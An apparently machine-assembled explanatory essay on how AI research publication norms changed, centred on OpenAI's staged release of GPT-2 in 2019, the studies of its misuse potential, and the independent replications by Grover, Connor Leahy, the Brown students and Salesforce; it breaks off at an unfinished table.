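# How universities and AI companies came to publish dangerous language models differently

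## What AI researchers shared before 2019, and why

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a sentence, it estimates how likely each possible next word is. By repeatedly choosing a word and predicting the next, it can write articles, answer questions or produce computer code. Universities and companies both build such models, and until 2019 their researchers followed much the same custom. They published a paper about each new model and usually posted the code, and often the trained model, for anyone to download. In February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, broke with this custom by withholding the largest version of its model GPT-2 because its staff feared that people would misuse it. By December 2026 the leading AI companies were sharing their strongest models only with approved partners or not at all.

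People fear misuses of language models ranging from mass-produced fake news to automated hacking and the design of chemical weapons. But over the same years, the models became valuable products and far more expensive to train, so a company that withholds one may be protecting the public, its profits or a costly investment. Telling these motives apart requires knowing what researchers used to share and what purposes sharing served.

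### What a research group can release

To make a language model, researchers write code that sets up a neural network, a large web of simple calculations with connections of varying strength. They feed the network text with some words hidden, and it guesses the missing words. After each round of guesses, the training program adjusts the connection strengths to make the next guesses slightly better. The final strengths, called the model weights, are a list of numbers, with hundreds of millions of them for a large model in 2018. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model without further help from the people who trained it.

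A research group can publish a paper explaining its method and results. It can also release model artifacts, which are everything a project produces besides the paper, including the training code, the training data, the weights and any altered versions of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence limits its use or the training data stay secret.

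Many releases are partial. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some groups published their code without the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well. Others described a system but withheld one component of the process that prepares its data. Each omission raises the skill and computing power an outsider needs to reproduce the result.

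The value of a model's weights depends on how much compute it takes to train the model. If training takes an afternoon on one machine, the code and data are nearly as useful as the weights, because anyone can run the training again. If it takes weeks on expensive hardware, only well-funded groups can attempt to replicate the model, which means training their own to be about as capable. Everyone else needs the weights, and downloading them saves poor university departments and fraudsters alike most of the cost of the model.

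### Papers, code and models online

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis in law at Oxford, gives a detailed account of how AI researchers shared their work. Between 2019 and 2021 he conducted 42 interviews with 37 people, mostly researchers at universities and company laboratories. He also attended four large conferences and collected thousands of tweets. His interviewees were not a random sample. Most of the researchers he emailed never replied, and he suspected that those who did cared more than their colleagues about risk or publication. Some seemed to see him as a kind of journalist and defended the field's existing habits. This bias affects his findings about researchers' opinions more than his findings about how they shared their work, because the sharing left plenty of public evidence.

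Before 2019, AI researchers shared their work mainly through conference papers. They sent papers of about eight pages to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, other researchers reviewed them for scientific merit, and the conference put the accepted papers on its website. Researchers often posted the same paper on arXiv, a free site for preprints, which are papers that may not have been reviewed. They put their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and reviewers viewed a link to it favourably. According to Shevlane, other researchers generally expected the model's weights too if repeating the training would take many weeks and thousands of dollars or more.

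Google's word2vec is an early example. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described two methods that needed little computation to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors captures some meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day. Google also posted vectors for 3 million words and phrases, which it had trained on about 100 billion words of news. Earlier researchers had shared their vectors too, and Mikolov and colleagues listed four websites where others could use and compare them.

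By the time Google released BERT in the autumn of 2018, training a language model's weights took far more computing than adapting them to a particular task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the words and word fragments in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles and trained a network to fill the gaps. They posted the code and the trained models, the larger of which had 340 million weights. According to TensorFlow (2020), Google's machine-learning software project, the initial training took four days on 16 TPUs, Google's specialised AI processors, or roughly 1,500 hours of processor time. Users who downloaded BERT only had to fine-tune it, by training it briefly on examples of one task, which took at most an hour on a single TPU. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, expected that most language researchers who used it would never need to do the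 initial training themselves.

### What the custom rewarded and what it left out

Shevlane analyses these habits as a "knowledge-control regime", a term he takes from Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project. Such a regime determines who may see, use, change or pass on a piece of knowledge, and what they owe others in return. Examples include patents, military classification and confidentiality between therapist and patient. A regime can rest on law or on a publication norm, which is a shared expectation about what researchers release, to whom and when. The norm in AI gave authors very little control. Once a paper was out, anyone could use its ideas, and the authors could demand only a citation.

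Publications and citations helped researchers' careers. Universities and company laboratories both considered publications when promoting people, and job advertisements asked for first-author papers at named conferences. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the word2vec team's follow-up paper by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, had more than 40,000 citations when it won an award for lasting influence at NeurIPS in 2023, according to The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023*. Mikolov later told CIIRC, a research institute in Prague, that the open code had mattered a good deal because it let others reproduce the results.

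Shevlane has this kind of checking in mind when he compares a project's code to a biologist's lab notebook. Other researchers who have the weights can also test whether the model performs as its makers reported, and they can build on it. BERT used a network design, the Transformer, that other Google researchers had already published along with working code. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as an earlier OpenAI model to compare the two fairly.

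These practices did not require anyone to consider what a stranger might do with the model. Reviewers judged scientific merit, and risks to society had no specific role in the process, as Shevlane summarizes it. He writes that AI systems travelled the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because researchers treated them as scientific findings, although they were also working machines.

Researchers did not always share everything. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained an image-recognition model on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million labelled pictures derived from the data behind its image search. Training took about two months on 50 graphics processors. The team, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, published its findings in full, including that accuracy kept rising as the number of pictures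 grew. Their model scored 79.2% on a standard test, compared with 76.4% for a model that the inventors of the same network design had posted online. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment, because JFT-300M was internal to Google, as *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), nobody outside the company really knew what was in the dataset, and Google had never published a datasheet describing it. Facebook also had datasets that its researchers used in papers but did not share.

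So a company could exchange papers freely and still keep an asset that rivals lacked. It is harder to explain why companies gave away as much as they did. Google's AI researchers had 178 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group, and many company researchers were under no pressure to make products. Shevlane admits he has no strong answer but offers several possibilities. The laboratories brought prestige and gave product teams in-house experts to consult, and some of their models ended up in products. The heads of the companies may simply have wanted to see AI advance, or they may have been waiting until AI was worth more money before becoming less academic. If that last guess is right, some of the openness would have ended once models earned money, even if nobody thought them dangerous.

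### How other fields handled dangerous results

Scientists elsewhere had already faced results that they thought too dangerous to publish freely, and Shevlane compares AI with three such fields.

In nuclear physics, the restraint began with a scientist, Leo Szilard. He read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and conceived of the neutron chain reaction a year later. With Nazism rising in Germany, he urged fellow physicists not to publish on it, but some of them thought a bomb was impossible or many years off. The debate ended during the Second World War, when the US government took the research into the Manhattan Project and imposed strict secrecy.

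Computer security researchers kept more control over what to publish. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet and disrupted much of it. Researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, and the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. A defence agency then paid for a centre to coordinate the response to such attacks. Many security experts later argued for publishing software flaws, because publicity pushes manufacturers to fix them. The usual practice became a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and publishes after giving it time to fix the flaw.

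Virologists faced the problem of publishing dangerous research in 2011, when two papers described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. After a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, the US government had created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on such cases. The board advised against publication and the government agreed, but other scientists argued that the world needed to know which mutations to watch for. Governments took the dispute to the World Health Organization. Journals published revised versions of both papers in 2012.

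No government played a comparable part in AI. Shevlane found that the US and other Western states were absent from publication decisions up to 2021, which left researchers and companies to make their own rules. They also agreed less about the danger than the physicists or virologists had. Some experts saw AI as a faulty tool that officials trusted too much, and others saw it as a technology on its way to exceeding human intelligence, so a rule that addressed one fear might do nothing about the other.

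### The first doubts, in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in February 2018, a year after a workshop in Oxford on the subject. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and campaign groups, and three of them worked at OpenAI. They accepted that openness had served the field well by letting researchers build on each other's work. They noted that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so for intellectual property reasons, such as the fear that a rival would get to the next result first. They asked whether security might sometimes also justify holding back or delaying publication.

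Brundage and colleagues proposed several options for study. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, at least in sensitive areas such as hacking. A provider could let customers use a model over the internet without revealing its technical details, an arrangement now known as API access. Or a group could share a result only with organisations that met set standards of security and ethics, a form of vetted access. They gave software that imitates a particular person's voice as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full.

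They saw limits to restricting publication. Other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and a determined, well-funded attacker could steal secret code. Restrictions would also slow down honest research. They warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was "corporate competitiveness". They wanted anyone who restricted publication to give reasons in public, so that others could judge them. Their model was the biologists' debate over making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. These were non-binding proposals for discussion.

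One organisation, OpenAI, did change its stated policy that year. In its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected to compensate by sharing more research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that it would need a great deal of money, but it did not connect that need with publishing less. (Eight years later, its chief executive set out the principles that publicly replaced this language, and they do not mention publishing research (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026).) The Charter did not include a test for deciding which results to hold back, so OpenAI's staff had to work one out when they finished GPT-2.

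## OpenAI holds back GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT, which OpenAI had released in 2018. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages worth reading, the researchers followed links that had earned at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT and more than four times as many as the larger version of BERT.

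GPT-2 wrote more coherently than any earlier model. Shevlane reproduces a story it wrote from a two-sentence prompt about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 added a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz and a valley with a natural fountain, and described the unicorns as "four-horned". OpenAI estimated in its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

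### How the staff decided

A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that people throughout the organisation tried out GPT-2 during 2018, as they did before almost every release. They asked one another whether they had built "deep fakes for text", a comparison with convincing forged videos, and many, including Cameron, did not know how worried to be. Some colleagues told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Another staff member recalled the false stories that had spread on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections, and GPT-2 could write similar stories on demand.

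The model kept improving as it trained. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the results for colleagues and noted how many attempts each had taken, so that nobody would mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The samples alarmed the colleagues further.

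The staff also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron and a member of OpenAI's policy team, "Robin", described the decision as partly symbolic. Cameron expected much more capable models within five years and thought researchers should practise withholding models before doing so became important, even if the practice looked like "a big joke" in 2019. An OpenAI employee who had helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI told Shevlane that acting on publication norms was harder than talking about them.

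Google's progress added urgency. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a network design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that Google would soon build a model with similar abilities and would not restrict it. If Google released its model first, holding back GPT-2 would achieve little, and OpenAI would lose the chance to shape discussion of what these models could do.

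Cameron gave this account in 2020, after a long public controversy, and may have remembered the reasons as tidier than they were. But OpenAI had already called the decision an experiment in its announcement and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Cost explains little, because many groups could afford to train a model like GPT-2. Profit is harder to rule out as a motive, because OpenAI announced in March 2019 that it would turn from a non-profit into a "capped-profit" company (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Yet eight months later it released the largest GPT-2 for free, which a company guarding a product is unlikely to have done.

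### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper and released the smallest of the model's four versions, along with code for generating text with it. It held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released the small model under a common open-source licence, with an added request to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce this request. Robin pointed out that such licences are of little use against, for example, an authoritarian government.

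In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, without promising to release the larger versions. Shevlane writes that the arrangement first looked like "partial release". In May OpenAI updated the announcement and introduced the term "staged release", which means releasing larger versions of a model one after another and watching for misuse between steps. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. The new term meant that people would expect the next version unless OpenAI gave a reason to stop, whereas under partial release it could have withheld the largest model indefinitely.

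The four steps were as follows.

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI made public | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M model, paper, code for generating text | 355M, 774M and 1.5B models, training code, training data |
| Early May | 355M model, sample texts from all four models, part of the training data | 774M and 1.5B models (partners only), most of the training data |
| August | 774M model, technical report, model agreement for sharing with partners | 1.5B model (partners only), most of the training data |
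| 5 November | 1.5B model, program for detecting its text | Most of the training data |

M and B stand for millions and billions of weights. Documents from the first months give the three smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M. OpenAI later explained in its public code repository, *gpt-2*, that it had miscounted, so "117M" and "124M" refer to the same model. File dates in a copy of the repository are consistent with releases on 3 May and 20 August, and Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the final release on 5 November. Microsoft's *gpt2-medium*, a description of the 355M version, describes the full training data, called WebText, as still private.

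When OpenAI released the 355M model, it considered how easily different people could generate coherent text with it, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon other groups might publish something similar. It believed many groups could already train a model of that quality. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. A model's marginal risk falls as other groups become able to build similar ones.

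By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a model as large as the 1.5B version. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway, more to give developers of future models one full example of a staged release than to keep such text generators out of circulation.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

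OpenAI gave four universities and research centres access to the unreleased models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news articles written with GPT-2. A person generated the articles and selected some to show to readers, much as the staff of a propaganda operation might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. The 72% therefore reflects the person's selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

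In November OpenAI cited another Cornell survey, this time as a reason to release the largest version of GPT-2. Readers gave text from the 355M model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. OpenAI pointed to the small difference between the last two scores, 0.19 points for a doubling in size.

A laboratory that reasons this way compares each new model with the one already public. It can take several small steps, each defensible, and arrive at a model it would not have released at the start. The score rose by 0.84 points from the 355M model to the 1.5B model, and most of that increase came in the step OpenAI took in August. The scores also don't measure volume. In February OpenAI had worried about deceptive text "at scale", and moderately believable articles that are easy to produce in large numbers could be a problem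 even if readers found each one no more convincing than before.

Another partner, a centre for the study of terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied how extremists could use the model. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist writings, and the resulting models generated propaganda for each ideology. This showed that GPT-2 could be useful to such groups, but not that any group was using it or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The University of Oregon studied biases in GPT-2's text, and OpenAI's staff tested the model for biases about gender, race and religion. OpenAI considered its own tests incomplete. When it released the weights, it also published a short description of the model's known problems.

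Detecting machine-written text proved difficult. OpenAI built a detector from another language model, RoBERTa, and trained it to tell the 1.5B model's output from the web pages in WebText. It detected about 95% of the generated text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in public use would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, because people write so much online. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would mislabel 50,000 in every million. Text from larger or fine-tuned models was harder to detect. Training the detector on larger models' output helped, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the 1.5B model. It also published the detector, although it recognised that people could use it to practise evading detection.

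OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence" that anyone had done so. This is reassuring about the smaller models, which anyone could download, but shows much less about the 1.5B model, which only partners and the groups that had made copies could have misused before November. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A careful spammer would leave little trace, especially if detectors worked poorly.

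### What researchers objected to

An analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people working on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's attempt to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and damaging openness. Some critics were less certain. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the machine learning teaching site fast.ai a day after the announcement, argued the case for release because few people had made it thoughtfully, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

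The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton was harsher. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) summarises his blog post, in which he suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. OpenAI was certainly seeking attention of a kind, since it had openly said that it wanted a public discussion, with the stated aim of getting researchers to talk about publication norms. But Cameron told Shevlane that the staff had expected a miserable reception and were not "naive" about how badly it would go. OpenAI had also admitted in the announcement that it chose its sample texts by hand, though it thought them fairly typical. The laboratory may still have welcomed publicity for itself, but this evidence makes it less likely that publicity was the main purpose.

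OpenAI had an answer from the start to the charge that holding back the model was futile. It knew that other researchers could reproduce it, but expected its strategy to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

Researchers also complained that they could not check OpenAI's results. A writer for DeepLearning.AI's newsletter argued in *How to Share Dangerous AI* that nobody could replicate GPT-2 without the code and detailed training information, but also reported that two graduate students had just done so. The complaint was stronger for researchers who lacked the money or time to train their own copy. OpenAI gave them the small model immediately, and in May it added about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting. Researchers could study the large models' writing from these samples, but could not prompt, modify or inspect the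 models themselves. Shevlane found that many researchers felt well placed to investigate GPT-2's risks and resented their exclusion. OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of giving researchers access when the two conflicted.

Others saw nothing in GPT-2 that deserved special treatment. The model had lowered the record on a standard test of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 18.3 to 17.5 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. One researcher joked on Twitter about the 0.8-point improvement: "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote in a blog that the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research.

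The joke was about one of GPT-2's smaller improvements. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, not a new method, and based its warning on the quality of the writing, which none of these tests measures directly. The critics were largely right about the method, but OpenAI had good grounds for saying that the quality of the text was new.

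In 2025 OpenAI itself presented the decision as overly cautious. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. An earlier wording, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, was "disproportionate". Miles Brundage, who had signed both the February announcement and the May update and later became OpenAI's policy lead, had left the company by the time he accused it of "rewriting history", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The 2019 documents support him at least in part. They show that OpenAI admitted its uncertainty, released a small model immediately and revised its plans as evidence came in. Cameron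 did mention preparing for more powerful models, but described steady, rapid progress over several years rather than a sudden leap.

### Why a warning sounds like a boast

Shevlane attributes part of the hostility to how researchers earn credit. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to show that it can do something risky that existing models cannot. But researchers get credit for new and powerful abilities, so a laboratory that warns of one is also claiming an advance, whether or not it wants the praise.

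Many university researchers already thought that company laboratories got too much credit. They believed that companies marketed their papers better and so got more citations than universities did for similar work. When OpenAI called GPT-2 dangerous, these researchers thought that another company was overstating its part in progress the whole field had made.

The publication system makes it hard to show that any single model is new enough to need special treatment. Conferences and employers reward the people named first and last on a paper, so most members of a large team get little credit for spending years on one project. Researchers publish many small improvements instead. An employee of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and campaign groups, asked Shevlane at what point research becomes risky if every step is only slightly better than the last.

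OpenAI had to point to something new about GPT-2, which also narrowed the discussion of harm. GPT-2 might have helped a government sort through citizens' messages, for instance, but BERT could do that about as well. Such surveillance may have been just as serious a danger as generated text, but withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent it. OpenAI concentrated on generated text because it could show a clear difference there.

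### What researchers thought they should share

Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, calls for keeping AI research open to all and also for restricting access when misuse would probably endanger the public. In their view, people weigh these aims differently mainly because they disagree about facts. They may disagree about whether misuse is more dangerous than concentrating AI in a few wealthy laboratories, whether restrictions delay misuse long enough to build defences, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive.

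OpenAI's case relied heavily on the last of these. Someone who expected rapid progress could support withholding GPT-2 for practice even while thinking it harmless, as Cameron did. But a researcher who expected slow progress could accept every result in OpenAI's reports and still see no reason to rehearse for models decades away.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also argued that researchers already decided what to release, when, and to whom, so publishing was never simply a choice between open and closed. Google had stated that it reviewed the risk of abuse before sharing its research, so it is somewhat less certain that Google would have released a rival to GPT-2 without restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for such decisions, partly to prevent the excuse for secrecy that the 2018 report had warned about. They suggested that researchers might assess risks before starting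 a project, as medical researchers do, but noted that this is harder in AI because general abilities have so many possible uses.

Zhang and colleagues found wider support for such procedures than the reaction to GPT-2 might suggest. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest model, they surveyed researchers whose papers had appeared at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 3,030 people they emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. They asked whether research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publishing it. They defined the review as a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, that could lead to a real decision such as withholding part of the work. Of those asked, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) and 33% disagreed.

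The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, with each person rating three. Of those asked about a general description of the methods, 84% said researchers must share it every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 meant that researchers should feel encouraged to share and 4 that they needed a very strong reason not to, the average was 3.46 for trained models, 3.54 for training data, 3.74 for code and 4.63 for results. So most researchers did not think they must always share a model's weights, even though many had objected when OpenAI withheld GPT-2's. Those who objected may have accepted withholding in general and disliked OpenAI's reasons or the way it acted, but the survey did not ask about GPT-2.

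Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and they had fewer influential publications. Zhang and colleagues still saw no worrying bias overall. They found no significant differences between university and company researchers in what they thought people should share. The largest gap was over trained models, which university researchers rated 3.54 on average and company researchers 3.05. Only 42 company researchers rated that item, and some respondents worked at both a university and a company.

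## Who copied GPT-2 and who held back

OpenAI could keep a model like GPT-2 out of circulation only if other laboratories waited too. Withholding the original achieves little once anyone can download an equivalent, so the least patient group able to build one determines when such a model becomes public. If ten groups could copy the model and each independently had a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all ten would wait would be about 35%.

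Shevlane treats the rest of 2019 as a test of whether AI researchers could agree on a delay, and he thinks the field was ill-suited to it. The ICML conference accepted more than 1,000 papers in 2020 from nearly 500 organisations, and over half came from universities alone. A university department has little power to stop its researchers from publishing. Most of the techniques behind GPT-2 had already been published. A paper about a famous model also helps a researcher's career, even if it is about how dangerous the model is.

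To copy GPT-2, a group needed code, data and compute. OpenAI had published part of the code, and the training text came from public web pages, so others could collect something similar. The main obstacle was compute, which Shevlane says would cost $25,000 to $50,000 from a cloud provider. Most students couldn't afford that, but a company or a government easily could.

### Grover, a model built to write fake news

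In late May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described a family of models called Grover. A team from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built it in about two months. Its three sizes matched GPT-2's 124M, 355M and 1.5B versions, but the team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Each article came with its web domain, date, authors and headline, and Grover learned to write the article text or any of these details from the rest. A user could supply a newspaper's domain and an invented headline and get an article in that newspaper's style. GPT-2 was much harder to steer, and some of OpenAI's critics had argued that propagandists would therefore have little use for it.

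The team hired online workers to rate several kinds of articles, 100 of each. Articles from known propaganda sites scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than the originals. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which depends largely on style, so the result does not show that Grover changed anyone's mind.

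The researchers also turned Grover into a detector of its own writing. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, it told human from machine text with 92% accuracy, while the best other model reached 73%. They concluded that the public needed strong generators to have strong detectors. The test favoured Grover, since its detector started from an earlier stage of the same training run as the generator, and a real propagandist would not give defenders a model so closely related to their own. But Zellers reported in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that the detector was 96% accurate on GPT-2's articles without having trained on any.

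The team posted its training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size. It sent the largest generator only to researchers who asked, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers told Shevlane that he searched for each applicant's name online and that a university email address helped. He thought withholding such models from researchers was the greater danger, and he kept the largest one off the internet mainly because posting it might "rub people the wrong way". In September the team made the largest generator public, reasoning that other large models already were.

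Grover existed partly because OpenAI had given outsiders so little. Zellers and his colleagues had asked to study GPT-2, and OpenAI offered them a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. They could not even change how the program chose among likely next words, which affects how easily a detector can spot the text. So they built their own model. (A few years later Zellers chose a job at OpenAI over one at a university.)

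### The student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to post it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already posted his code and a model slightly larger than the 355M GPT-2. He had never worked with a Transformer before. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project, and Google gave him about $43,000 worth of compute.

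Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that its warnings made copying the model more attractive to him. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy within a day or so and described possible misuses, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy accepted the point but still leaned towards release. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought the copy itself would do little harm, but argued that laboratories would one day build truly dangerous systems and would need to take their time without other researchers mocking them or racing ahead. Leahy immediately decided against release, because he did not want to be the "famous case" of someone breaking the new norm.

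Clark later grew wary of using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He called this "a big problem" in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, though he was writing about government regulation, not publishing.

Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. With OpenAI's help, he tested it properly and published the scores in *Addendum*. Its perplexity on the LAMBADA test was 109, compared with GPT-2's 8.6. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it because someone might save compute by starting from it, and because releasing it would undermine what he had come to believe. The Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes him as the founder of EleutherAI, a group that later released its own models.

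OpenAI could persuade Leahy because he had announced his plan in advance and was willing to talk, but it had no way to do this with every capable student.

### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774M model, two master's students at Brown University posted the weights of their own 1.5B model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues observed that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it. The students worked from Grover's code and kept most of its settings. By posting that code, the Grover team had helped others publish a large generator before it was ready to publish its own.

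According to Shevlane, the model trained by two students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests and better than the 774M version. They estimated that one training run cost $50,000, but they had used about $500,000 worth of free compute on ten attempts, the first of which turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000 by taking more than a month. The two had also wanted to study GPT-2 but had not received access. When they wrote to the GPT-2 researchers at OpenAI for technical advice, they got no reply.

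They also posted OpenWebText, their reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The dataset outlasted the model, and four years later people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

In September the business-software company Salesforce released a still larger model, described in *CTRL* (2019) by Keskar, McCann and colleagues. It had 1.63 billion weights, making it the largest model that anyone could download at the time. Users steered it with short codes. For example, the code for reviews with a rating of 1.0 produced an angry customer's complaint, and a made-up CNN web address produced a news story.

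The Salesforce team assessed the risk of misuse more formally than the other copiers had. It worked through imagined scenarios and asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release. It added a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and an email address where users could report what they were doing. OpenAI was helping the Partnership develop guidance on publishing at the time. OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), listed the decision to publish CTRL among the first trials of a process based on that work. The release undercut OpenAI's own delay, although it had gone through the kind of review OpenAI encouraged.

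Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that he later accepted they were dangerous and argued that this was a reason to publish them.

### Why Google gave the copiers free compute

All four groups trained their models on Google's cloud service. The students got their processors free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends researchers Google's TPUs. Leahy told Shevlane that he had "basically given up" because his allotment was too small. But when the programme's staff asked for feedback, he mentioned that copying GPT-2 would take a whole "pod" of linked TPUs, and they offered him one. The Brown students applied through the website without success, then reached the head of the programme through someone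 at their university. He was happy to help but asked them to publish quietly, because Leahy's project had drawn so much attention.

Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found it all funny. Gokaslan had a more plausible explanation. Code for a large model has to be written for a particular kind of chip, and for a while such models were much easier to train on Google's TPUs than on NVIDIA's graphics processors. Every published copy of GPT-2 helped advertise that advantage, and a company that wanted to build on it would have to rent TPUs. This is a student's interpretation of Google's motives, but it fits what NVIDIA did next. In August 2019, NVIDIA published code for training very large models on its own processors and demonstrated it on Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion weights. Gokaslan said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train something like GPT-2.

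NVIDIA released Megatron's training code but kept the weights. Robin, the member of OpenAI's policy team, pointed out to Shevlane that a chip seller earns money when people train models, so it has good reason to give away training code and less reason to give away a finished model. For anyone trying to slow the spread of GPT-2, the code was nearly as unwelcome as the weights would have been, because it meant more groups had to agree to wait.

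### The companies that waited

Several other laboratories had models that they could have posted. Shevlane pieced together their decisions from company statements and interviews.

| Group and date | Model | What it kept back | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
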